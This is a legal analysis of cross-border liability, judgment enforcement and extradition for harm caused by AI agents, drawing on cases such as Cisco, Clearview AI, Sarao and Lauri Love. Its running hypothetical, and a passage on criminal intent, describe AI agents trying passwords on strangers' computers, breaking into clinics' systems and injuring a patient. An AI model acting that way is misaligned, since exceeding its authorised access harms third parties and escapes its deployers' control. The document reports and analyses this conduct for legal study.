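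The agent itself might also agree to terms. A US statute on electronic signatures covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks its definition is broad enough to include modern AI agents. If the Singapore firm's agent had registered on the clinics' website and accepted terms that named a German court, the clinics could argue that the firm had consented to German jurisdiction. They could not argue this if the agent bypassed the registration page and so never accepted the terms.

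### When an American supplier helps a foreign state

Some victims want to sue an American technology company because a foreign government used its products against them. For decades, many relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives US federal courts jurisdiction over claims by foreigners for torts that violate international law. On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court largely closed this route in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*.

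The claimants were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. They alleged that Cisco had designed, partly in California, a surveillance system for the Chinese authorities, and that the authorities had used it to find, arrest and torture them. Their case had an unusually strong American connection. The Court had already barred claims over violations outside the United States and claims against foreign corporations.

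The Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law. The majority reasoned that this power belongs to Congress and that such cases interfere with foreign policy. If there is no right to sue over the violation itself, there is also no right to sue a company that helped with it. The ruling left in place three eighteenth-century categories (piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct), but none is likely to help a victim of an AI agent.

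One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the Act does not cover people who only assist a torturer.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Court had shut out almost everyone who might sue over a violation of international law. The majority replied that the Court had never created such a claim, but acknowledged that many claimants had won large settlements. Victims have therefore lost more than the small number of successful judgments suggests. However, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* points out that companies could spend years and a lot of money defending such cases, whatever their merits.

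If an American developer knowingly built agents that helped a foreign police force hunt dissidents, the dissidents could still try an ordinary tort claim under state or foreign law. They would have to sue within the time limits, and the judge might send the case to the country that had persecuted them, though only if a court there were a realistic alternative. The ruling doesn't affect the German clinics, because they allege carelessness.

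### The clinic case in three courts

A German court would probably hear the patient's claims against both companies, because the injury happened in Germany. It would probably also hear the clinics' claims if the agent damaged data on servers in their own buildings. If the booking system was in Amsterdam, the clinics would have to persuade the court that the damage occurred in Germany.

German law would then almost certainly apply. For the claim against the US developer, the first step of Article 5 leads to German law because the patient lives in Germany and the developer sells its model there. Article 5 may not determine the law for the claim against the Singapore firm, which built its agent for its own use and did not market it. A court would probably then return to Article 4, which also leads to German law. The main drawback of suing in Germany is that a successful claimant might have to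 enforce the judgment in Singapore or the United States.

Singapore's courts have jurisdiction over a company registered in Singapore. The firm could ask the court to pause the case, arguing that Germany is clearly the more appropriate place to hear it, but it might prefer to defend itself at home.

Singapore's law is less favourable to the patient. Its Court of Appeal confirmed the "double actionability" rule in *Rickshaw Investments* (2006). Under this rule, someone who sues in Singapore over a tort committed abroad must normally have a valid claim under both Singapore law and the law of the place of the tort. Singapore has no general equivalent of the EU's product liability rules, so the patient would probably have to prove negligence.

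The clinics' claim might depend on where the tort took place. Singapore's courts do not automatically reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, but German law usually rejects them. The clinics would therefore argue that the tort happened in Singapore, where the firm set the agent's permissions, and that only Singapore law applies, while the firm would argue that it happened in Germany.

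If the US developer has its headquarters in California, the courts there have general jurisdiction over it. They probably have no jurisdiction over the Singapore firm. The firm bought access to the developer's model, but the agent harmed nobody in California, and the developer's terms do not give the clinics a right to sue the firm there.

The developer would probably ask the Californian court to suspend the case so that it could be heard in Germany. The clinics could reply that the people who trained and tested the model, and most of the documents, are in California. The developer would point out that the patient, the doctors and the damaged computers are in Germany, and that a German court can hear claims against both companies together. *Stangvik* suggests that the developer would have a good chance. But if the judge made the developer promise to pay any final German judgment, as the heart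 valve maker had promised, the clinics would no longer have to worry about enforcing that judgment.

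## Can a judgment or a regulator's order be enforced abroad?

If the patient wins in Germany, German authorities can seize the defendants' property only in Germany. If the Singapore firm owns nothing there and refuses to pay, the patient must go to a court in a country where the firm has assets. That court must first decide, under its own rules, whether to recognise the judgment, meaning accept it as binding.

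Enforcing a court judgment from one EU country in another is mostly a formality. Under the Brussels Ia Regulation, Irish authorities would enforce a German judgment much as they would an Irish one, even against a company from outside the EU. Elsewhere, the outcome usually depends on national law, because the main treaty has few members so far.

### The Hague Judgments Convention

That treaty is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation. The treaty obliges courts in each member country to enforce civil judgments from the others without reconsidering who was right.

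According to the HCCH, the Convention applies in every EU country except Denmark, and in Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed it in March 2022 but has not ratified it, and neither Singapore nor China has signed. American and Chinese companies built most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, so the Convention will not help most victims who sue a developer in their own country's courts. Lexology's *Hague Judgments Convention* (2022) explains that Article 29 lets existing members refuse treaty relations with a new member, so the EU could refuse them with China even if China joined.

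The Convention excludes several subjects that matter for AI agents, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property and most competition cases. If an agent published the clinics' medical records, the Convention would not cover a judgment for breach of privacy. It also covers only final decisions on the merits, which excludes an order freezing the firm's bank account before trial.

A judgment must also pass a filter in Article 5. Most of the conditions there concern a link between the defendant and the country where the court sat. The defendant may have been resident there, for instance, or had a branch there whose activities led to the claim, or defended the case without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. One such link is enough. For torts, Article 5(1)(j) offers an alternative with two requirements:

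- The claim arises from death, physical injury, or damage to or loss of tangible property.
- The act or omission that directly caused the harm occurred in the country where the court sat, regardless of where the harm occurred.

This is much narrower than the rule in *Bier*, which lets a court hear a case because the damage occurred in its country. A German court can therefore have jurisdiction under its own law but issue a judgment that no other member has to enforce.

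If the firm that deployed the agent were in London, the Convention would apply. The clinics' lost income would fail the first requirement if the agent had only locked staff out of the booking system, but might meet it if the income was lost because the agent had burned out a server. Deleted data is a borderline case because it is hard to call data tangible.

The patient's injury is clearly the right kind of harm, but the second requirement is harder to meet. The firm set the agent's permissions in London and failed to supervise it there. The patient could reply that the agent's command directly caused the injury and took effect on a computer in Germany, but the agent sent it from Ireland. No court appears to have decided which of these places counts.

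The Convention would be more useful if the victims sued the London firm in England. An English judgment against an English company passes the filter whatever the type of loss, so the clinics could enforce it in France if the firm had moved its money there.

A court can refuse to enforce a judgment that passes the filter only on limited grounds, such as fraud, late notice to the defendant, a conflicting judgment or a clear breach of public policy. It can also refuse to enforce the part of a damages award that exceeds the victim's actual loss. This exception would weaken Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses, at least against developers that keep their assets abroad. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result without the Convention in 1992, when it refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment.

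### Recognition in the United States and Singapore

The Convention leaves national law in place, and some national rules are more generous. In the United States, state law mostly governs recognition, and most states have adopted one of two model statutes. California uses the 2005 version. It covers final judgments for a sum of money, but not fines or taxes, and it does not require the foreign country to enforce Californian judgments in return.

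A California court must refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the foreign legal system lacks impartial courts or fair procedures, or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. It may also refuse for reasons such as fraud, late notice or a conflict with public policy.

Lack of jurisdiction is the defence most likely to matter in a case about an AI agent, because California courts also apply their own standards to decide whether the foreign court had jurisdiction. The defendant can therefore argue again at the enforcement stage, after the victim has won, that it did not target Germany.

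A German judgment is harder to enforce in Singapore. Singapore's courts register judgments from a list of countries that does not include Germany. Singapore and the EU both belong to the Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, but that treaty applies only when the parties agreed in advance where to sue, and the clinics and the firm had no such agreement.

The remaining route is the common law, the rules that judges have developed from case to case. Under these rules, a Singapore court will enforce a final foreign judgment for a fixed sum if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or accepted its courts' jurisdiction. Causing damage there is not enough. Fraud, an unfair procedure and public policy are again defences.

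The English Court of Appeal applied much the same rule in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990). People exposed to Cape's asbestos at a factory in Texas had won a judgment there against the company, which had not defended the case. The English court refused to enforce it because Cape itself had not been present in the United States, although a subsidiary had marketed its asbestos there.

A company with no assets in the victim's country may therefore do best to ignore the lawsuit. It will probably lose, but the victim may have to sue again in the company's home country. If the company defends itself on the merits, it normally accepts the court's jurisdiction and makes the judgment enforceable at home.

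### The AI Act's reach over foreign companies

Regulators often find it easier to make rules for foreign companies than to collect money from them. Courts traditionally don't enforce another country's fines, and the Hague Judgments Convention excludes administrative matters.

The AI Act formally applies to many companies outside the EU. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as well as foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. The preamble refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", which suggests that an accidental break-in alone would not bring the Singapore firm under the Act. The US developer is covered because it sells its model in Europe.

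A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign and tell the AI Office if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". A similar duty will later apply to providers of high-risk systems.

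The representative gives the authorities a contact in Europe. However, the Commission can fine only the developer for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, and the representative does not have to pay those fines.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the later deadline for high-risk systems the most significant change for most businesses. The dates below also draw on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and on guidance from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

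| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models, including the duty to appoint a representative |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers, and most transparency rules, for example on chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Two more bans, and rules on marking AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
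| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery |

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model and order the developer to reduce its risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026, an early example of its supervision. The maximum fine for a banned use of AI is 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, and authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, according to the consultancy EY.

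For an ordinary IT agent, the model's developer currently has more duties under the Act than the company that deploys the agent. This is partly because of the delay, though it won't matter much for agents that never count as high-risk.

In the United States, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to name an agent for service of process, meaning someone in the country who can accept legal papers on their behalf, before they offer their systems there. It would also create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January.

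Such an agent would save a victim months of trying to deliver court papers abroad and make it harder for a developer to claim it never heard of the case, but it would not give the victim any assets to seize.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is the best test so far of whether Europe can enforce its rules against a foreign AI company. It collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces. It says it has more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that it had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and fined it almost 100 million euros in total.

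In Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), two newsrooms found that Clearview had paid none of its European fines by April 2025. It also appeared not to have obeyed the regulators' orders to delete Europeans' data. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* also reports that the company has not paid, and that it appealed only in Britain.

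The Greek regulator had trouble even delivering its decision to fine Clearview 20 million euros. According to Solomon, it sent the decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview picked it up. The regulator then could not begin collecting the fine because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. One Greek official said the regulator had never expected to be paid and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

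The GDPR's duty to appoint a representative did not help either, because Clearview ignored it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that the Dutch regulator counted this as a further breach when it fined the company 30.5 million euros. The fine is final because Clearview never objected to it, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024), but that does not make it easier to collect. A company that does not care about its standing in Europe could ignore the AI Act's duty to appoint a representative in the same way.

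Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it at all, since it has no office or customers in the EU. British courts have examined a version of this argument:

- **May 2022:** the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, fines Clearview about 7.5 million pounds and orders it to stop collecting and to delete UK residents' data.
- **2023:** a tribunal finds that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction to do so.
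- **October 2025:** the Upper Tribunal largely reverses that ruling and sends the case back to the first tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.
- **October 2026:** the Court of Appeal hears Clearview's further appeal. No judgment appears to have followed by early December.

The GDPR and its British version apply to a foreign company whose use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU or the UK, respectively. The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's use of data met this test and that working for foreign police forces did not exempt it, according to a statement from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview says that it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial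 recognition as monitoring* (2026).

One of the disputed points could matter for suppliers of AI agents. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judges may have to decide whether Clearview's data use "relates to" monitoring that its customers carry out. If it does, a supplier can come under British privacy law because of what its customers do with its product. The law could then also apply to a developer whose model powers someone else's surveillance agent.

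But the appeal concerns only Britain's power to make rules for Clearview and apply them. If the Commissioner wins and Clearview still refuses to pay, he will face the same problem as the Greek regulators, because an American court is unlikely to collect a British fine.

Clearview is an extreme case, though. Experts told Solomon that regulators have had far more success with Google, Amazon and Meta, which have offices and income in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like those companies than like Clearview. A small developer with no European business, or a deployer like the Singapore firm, is closer to Clearview.

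### Laws that block foreign orders

Some countries go beyond declining to help. They forbid their courts to enforce certain foreign judgments, or their companies to obey certain foreign laws.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 stops US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected free speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. If Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, had won a defamation suit against OpenAI in Australia over ChatGPT's false statements about him, OpenAI could have used this Act to resist payment in California. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 bars its courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages, such as the triple damages that American courts grant in competition cases. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions,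 mainly on Cuba and Iran.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 may affect victims of AI agents more directly. It requires organisations in China to get official approval before giving foreign courts or police any data stored in the country, so a Chinese developer might have to withhold an agent's logs even if it wanted to cooperate.

None of these laws would stop a court from enforcing an ordinary judgment for a patient's injury. Political retaliation is a greater concern for regulators. In February 2025 President Donald Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules unfairly burdened American technology companies. A European regulator may hesitate to impose a large fine on an American developer even if it could collect the money.

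### Practical levers

The threat of losing a market can make a company comply when a court order would not. An AI company that earns billions of euros in Europe will usually pay a fine rather than have its product withdrawn. Clearview says it has no European customers, which is one reason this threat has had little effect on it.

A regulator can also put pressure on a company's customers and directors. According to Solomon, the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risked large penalties if they used Clearview, and looked into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. The French authority reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act in the United States but did not have to help. Campaigners have since turned to criminal law in Austria.

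A country could also require payment companies to block payments to developers that ignore its courts. Since 2006, American law has required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking payments to illegal online gambling sites, many of which are abroad. Blocking payments to developers would also cut off their lawful customers, and the developers could switch to cryptocurrency.

For a private claimant, property that a local court can reach is more useful than any of this. A German court can order a developer's German customers to pay the victim what they owe the developer. But if the customers owe the developer's Irish subsidiary, the money belongs to the subsidiary, and the victim may have to go after the developer's shares in it.

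### The German judgment abroad

Suppose a German court orders the US developer and the Singapore firm to pay the patient 200,000 euros, and orders the firm to pay the clinics 1 million euros.

The patient can collect the full sum from either company, and the developer is the better choice. It does business in Germany and elsewhere in the EU, so it may have money there that the patient can reach. It also has a reputation to protect and would probably pay once it had run out of appeals. If it refused, the patient could take the judgment to California. The developer's sales in Germany would support the German court's jurisdiction, as Ford's sales did in the Montana case, and compensation for an injury is unlikely to offend Californian public policy. The developer's best objection would be that the agent belonged to a customer in Singapore and had nothing to do with those sales, but this would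 be weaker if the developer had defended the case in Germany without contesting jurisdiction.

The clinics have a judgment only against the firm. If the firm ignored the German lawsuit and had no presence in Germany, Singapore's courts will not enforce the judgment. The clinics would have to sue again in Singapore before the time limit expired, and would again face the uncertainty about purely financial loss. If the firm sent lawyers to Germany to argue that it had been careful, the clinics could sue in Singapore for the 1 million euros as a debt, and the judge would not reconsider whether the firm was at fault.

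The clinics should therefore find out what the firm owns, and where, before they sue. A bank account in Dublin would help them more than the Hague Convention, because the Irish authorities would enforce the German judgment against the account even if the firm had never responded. Servers that the firm rents would not help, because they belong to the host.

The clinics would receive none of the money from a regulator's fine. A European authority that fined the Singapore firm would probably also have no more success collecting it than Greece had in New York.

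## Can someone be prosecuted or extradited?

The threat of prosecution may influence people whom a lawsuit would not, because nobody can insure against a prison sentence or treat it as a cost of business, as a company can with a damages award. But prosecutors have to prove more than the clinics would in a civil claim, and if the accused is abroad, another state has to hand them over.

### Which states may prosecute

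A state can prosecute crimes committed on its territory. Many states, including Germany under section 9 of its Criminal Code, treat a crime as happening both where the accused acted and where the harm took effect. Germany can therefore prosecute someone whose actions in Singapore cause a computer to fail in Hamburg.

The classic international case on harmful effects also concerned an accident. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the steamer's officer of the watch for manslaughter. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. The judges considered the officer's alleged negligence on the French ship inseparable from its effects on the Turkish one. Treaties later changed the rule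 for collisions at sea, but states still rely on the court's reasoning about effects.

In claiming jurisdiction over acts committed elsewhere, American courts have traditionally referred to effects that the accused intended, as the Supreme Court did in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911). If an AI agent unexpectedly accessed computers in another country, its deployer could deny intending any effects there, but that would not help against a German charge of negligence.

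A state may also prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad. An AI agent has no nationality, so this depends on the nationality of the person behind it. Finally, a state may prosecute conduct abroad that threatens its security or basic functions, such as spying or forging its currency. Countries whose government agencies were among the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign could prosecute on this basis.

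If several states claim jurisdiction over the same case, no general rule gives one of them priority. An acquittal in Singapore would not necessarily prevent a second trial in Germany.

### Whose intent counts

Most computer crimes require intent or knowledge, and in law an AI agent has neither. Prosecutors therefore have to prove what a human being had in mind. The exact requirement differs between countries and between offences:

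| Country | Unauthorised access | Damage or disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Intent, which includes accepting a risk | The same, but negligence is enough if a person is injured |
| United States (federal law) | Intentional access | Recklessness can be enough, if the access was intentional |
| Britain | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Recklessness can be enough, if the accused knew the act was unauthorised |
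| Singapore | Knowingly using a computer to gain unauthorised access | Knowledge that the act will cause an unauthorised change |

A user who orders an agent to break into the clinics' booking system is easy to convict if prosecutors have the prompt. Krook would treat the user as an accomplice or conspirator if the agent carried out the final act. Because the agent is not a person, a court might more naturally find that the user committed the crime with a tool. English law reached a similar result long ago with a human go-between, in a case Krook recounts. Saunders gave a poisoned apple to his wife, who, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

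A user who takes a known risk is a harder case. Suppose an IT manager sees in the logs that an agent has tried passwords on strangers' computers, but turns off the approval step anyway because it slows the work down. In Germany, the manager has "conditional intent" if he recognises that the agent might break in and accepts that. If he seriously trusts that it will not, he is only negligent, and negligence is not enough for any of the German hacking offences. An email in which he wrote "if it gets in somewhere, so be it" could decide the case by showing that he accepted the risk.

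Under the American and British rules, recklessness is enough for the damage, but prosecutors must still prove that the manager meant the agent to gain access, or knew that what he was doing was unauthorised. American prosecutors could try to prove knowledge through "wilful blindness", which requires that the accused believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A general awareness that agents sometimes misbehave falls well short of that standard.

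A user who gives the agent a lawful task, with no warning signs, has committed no hacking offence in any of the four countries. Criminal law may still apply if somebody is hurt, because many countries punish people who carelessly cause injury or death. Carelessly causing a loss of data or income doesn't lead to criminal liability in the same way, so prosecutors could have a case over the injured patient but not over the clinics' loss of 2.3 million euros.

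### Krook's 20 outcomes

Krook tested the gap in criminal law with five invented scenarios, mostly under British law. In the first, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. The others involve a user who deliberately orders a crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a chain of agents that instruct one another. Krook considered four parties in each: the user, the agent, the developer and a human "tasker" the agent hires online for physical jobs, such as renting a van.

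Of the 20 outcomes, one is clear liability, for the user who ordered the crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew or intended, or how careless they were. In the remaining nine, the party is not liable.

Five of those nine are the agent itself, which current law can never hold liable, and the other four appear to be two users and two developers. In every scenario at least one person might still be guilty, even if only the tasker. But the clinic case has no tasker, and without the tasker in the pyramid scheme, there would be nobody to convict.

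The count can't be used to estimate how often crimes by agents would go unpunished, because Krook chose the scenarios to illustrate problems. The unidentified user also counts as not liable, though the difficulty may be finding him rather than a gap in the law. For users whose agent commits a worse crime than they ordered, Krook relies on a 1985 rule that made people liable for crimes they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. In some of the scenarios where liability is conditional, a conviction is therefore harder to get than Krook suggests.

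To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers who run commonly known risks, and a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole. These offences could work within one country, but they would be much weaker across borders until other countries adopted them, because a state rarely extradites anyone for something that is legal under its own law.

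### How extradition works

Extradition is usually based on a treaty. Germany can surrender people without one, but the United States can do so only in narrow circumstances. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so even an identified hacker in China would be out of reach of American courts while he stayed there.

The crime must also be serious enough for extradition. Modern treaties typically require that it carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in both countries. Older treaties often list the crimes they cover, and some of those lists predate computers.

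Dual criminality requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A court can test this by comparing the legal definitions of the two offences or by asking whether the alleged conduct would be a crime in its own country. British courts take the second approach, so a suspect cannot avoid extradition merely because the two countries use different names for the crime.

States differ most in the evidence they require for extradition. An American judge looks for "probable cause" to believe that the accused committed the crime. Britain does not require many countries, including the United States, to show that there is a case to answer, and German courts rarely examine the evidence. If Germany asked the United States to extradite a developer's executive, it would need evidence connecting the executive to the break-in. Much of that evidence might be in the agent's activity log in Singapore.

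Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. The German constitution allows it only to other EU states and to international courts, and Chinese law forbids it. The United States and Britain generally extradite theirs.

Human rights law can also block an extradition request. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not send a German murder suspect to Virginia, where he faced years on death row. Hacking suspects more often cite prison conditions, long sentences or their health. Some also argue that the trial should take place at home. Britain created a "forum bar" for this argument in 2013, after a ten-year dispute over Gary McKinnon, whom the United States accused of hacking its military computers.

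If a state refuses to extradite one of its citizens, some treaties require it to submit the case to its own prosecutors instead. The prosecutors must consider it seriously, but they may still drop it for lack of evidence.

### Navinder Sarao and Lauri Love

Two British cases show how these rules work for people who used computers at home to affect a distant country.

Navinder Sarao traded futures from his house in west London. The United States accused him of "spoofing", which Clifford Chance's *Guidance from the High Court on spoofing as a criminal offence* (2016) describes as placing and cancelling orders to manipulate a market. Sarao allegedly placed large sell orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that he planned to cancel, creating the appearance of heavy selling, and profited from the resulting price movement. According to the American allegations in the High Court's *Sarao v The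 Government of the USA* (2016), each cycle of spoofing takes only seconds, so custom-built trading software helps spoofers.

The request contained 22 allegations covering the years 2009 to 2014 and linked Sarao to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. His lawyers argued that spoofing was illegal in the United States but not in Britain, according to the first ruling (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2016). They also argued that any trial should take place in Britain.

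They lost on both points. The High Court looked at the conduct and found that making offers he did not intend anyone to accept could break three British statutes on fraud and financial markets. Simmons & Simmons' *Alleged spoofer, Navinder Sarao, to be extradited to the United States* reports that the court considered dual criminality "amply" satisfied. Britain surrendered him in November 2016, and within days he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. He also helped prosecutors with other cases. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement.

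American prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a program to Sarao's specifications. He stood trial in Chicago in 2019. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on whether he had aided the spoofing, and prosecutors dropped the case. The developer of a general-purpose AI model is much further from any particular crime than Thakkar, who had built a tool for one trader.

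Lauri Love avoided extradition to the United States, which accused him of breaking into the computers of the US Army, NASA, the Federal Reserve and other agencies from his home in England in 2012 and 2013. A judge approved his extradition, but the High Court overturned the decision in February 2018. It applied the forum bar, largely because of his ties to Britain and his need for his family's support. It also found that extradition would be oppressive, because he had Asperger syndrome, depression and serious physical illness, and was likely to attempt suicide in an American prison. The judges wanted Britain to prosecute him instead, but no British trial appears to have followed.

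The forum bar can also protect people who are not in poor health. In the same year the High Court used it to stop the extradition of Stuart Scott, a former HSBC currency trader. According to LEXLAW, the United States alleged that he had used inside knowledge of a large currency trade by Cairn Energy to profit the bank. Cairn was a British company, so most of the harm had occurred in Britain. In most AI incidents abroad, the location of the harm would favour extradition, since the victims are in the requesting state.

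A later ruling, the UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri (Appellant) v Government of the United States of America (Respondent)* (2025), changed how British courts treat people who never left the country. The accused had allegedly used inside information about American companies to make almost $2 million, but he had traded in Britain through a British broker. Lower courts had treated his conduct as happening in the United States because it affected American markets. The Supreme Court held that only the place where he physically acted mattered.

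The judges then swapped the countries, imagining a person in the United States who traded through an American broker on information about British companies. British law would not have punished that person for insider dealing, so the court refused extradition. The judges said Britain should allow other states the jurisdiction it claims for itself "but no more". Clifford Chance's *UK Supreme Court narrows test for extradition* (2025) points out that the ruling casts doubt on some extraditions courts had already approved.

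Sarao's extradition might still be allowed under the new test, because British law also punishes people abroad who create a misleading impression in a British market. The ruling would not usually help an ordinary hacker either, since Britain claims jurisdiction over foreigners who break into computers on its territory. It matters more for new AI offences. If Britain made it a crime to deploy a dangerous agent but limited the offence to deployments within Britain, it could not extradite a British deployer whose agent caused harm in the United States.

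Prosecutors alleged that Sarao and Love each meant his computer to do exactly what it did, so neither case settles what happens when nobody wanted the result. In spoofing cases, the software itself can help prove intent. At the trial of Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the American spoofing law, his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted a program whose orders worked as decoys. An AI agent's developer and deployer may never have written down the harmful steps, which would leave prosecutors with only the prompt, the permissions and any ignored warnings as evidence.

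### The two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalize hacking and several other computer offenses, and to claim jurisdiction over those committed on their territory. Germany and the United States are parties, but Singapore is not.

Article 24 makes these crimes extraditable if both countries punish them with a maximum of at least one year in prison. The parties must treat them as part of any extradition treaty they have with each other, and a state that needs a treaty to extradite can use the Convention as one. A state that refuses because the suspect is its citizen, or because it claims jurisdiction itself, must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks.

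All of this applies only to the crimes the Convention defines. For hacking, the access or interference must be intentional and "without right", so negligently releasing an agent is not covered.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually cover more countries. Article 37 provides for extradition and includes a similar duty to prosecute citizens whom a state won't surrender. The convention's hacking offences also require intent. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States was not among them.

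Ratification has been slow. VOV World reported that Vietnam ratified in April 2026, as one of the first three countries to do so. The other two appear to be Qatar and Azerbaijan. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* recorded many new signatures between then and late September, including Germany's in June, but no fourth ratification. The treaty was still 37 short of the 40 ratifications it needs.

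Even after the treaty takes effect, states can limit its use for extradition. Azerbaijan accepts it as a legal basis for extradition with all other parties, while Vietnam accepts it only with parties that also accept it as one.

### Companies

No state can extradite a company, because extradition means arresting a person and transporting them to a court. A prosecutor can still charge a foreign company where the law allows it, and since 2016 American federal rules have let prosecutors serve a criminal summons on a company abroad. If the company does not appear in court, the court may have little to act against except the company's local assets.

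Prosecuting a company also doesn't remove the problem of intent, because prosecutors still need a human being who committed a crime. American federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. British prosecutors have traditionally had to find guilt among the most senior managers.

The Budapest Convention requires states to make companies liable, though not necessarily under criminal law, when poor supervision by a senior person allowed somebody working for the company to commit a crime covered by the convention. The offender must be a "natural person", so the rule does not apply if an AI agent broke in by itself.

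Krook suggests borrowing an Australian idea called "systems intentionality", under which courts infer a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A developer that released agents with hardly any testing could then count as reckless even if no individual employee was. A 2024 decision of Australia's High Court, *Productivity Partners*, supports the idea, but that was a civil case about a college's unfair treatment of students. A criminal court might hesitate to let a jury apply the same reasoning.

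"Failure to prevent" offences are a more familiar solution. Britain already uses them for bribery, tax evasion and fraud, partly to cover conduct abroad. But its fraud offence requires an associated "person" to have committed the fraud, so a copy of it for AI would not cover agents that act alone. The offence Australia is considering after the Medicare intrusion would avoid this gap because it would depend on whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent harm from its model.

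Executives can also be guilty without intent under some American laws. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a food warehouse. He had delegated sanitation to others, but he had the authority to prevent the problem. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, but extradition would require a much higher maximum sentence than the minor offence in *Park* carried.

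### France's investigation of X and Grok

A French investigation is a more recent test of whether the United States will help a foreign prosecutor against an American AI company. It concerns the social media platform X and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok mostly responded to users rather than acting as an agent, but a case about an agent would face the same obstacles.

Paris prosecutors opened the case after complaints in January 2025 and later widened it, partly because Grok had spread Holocaust denial, according to The Journal. They searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 (AP, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*, 2026) and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews on 20 April. The suspected crimes include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and in creating sexual deepfakes.

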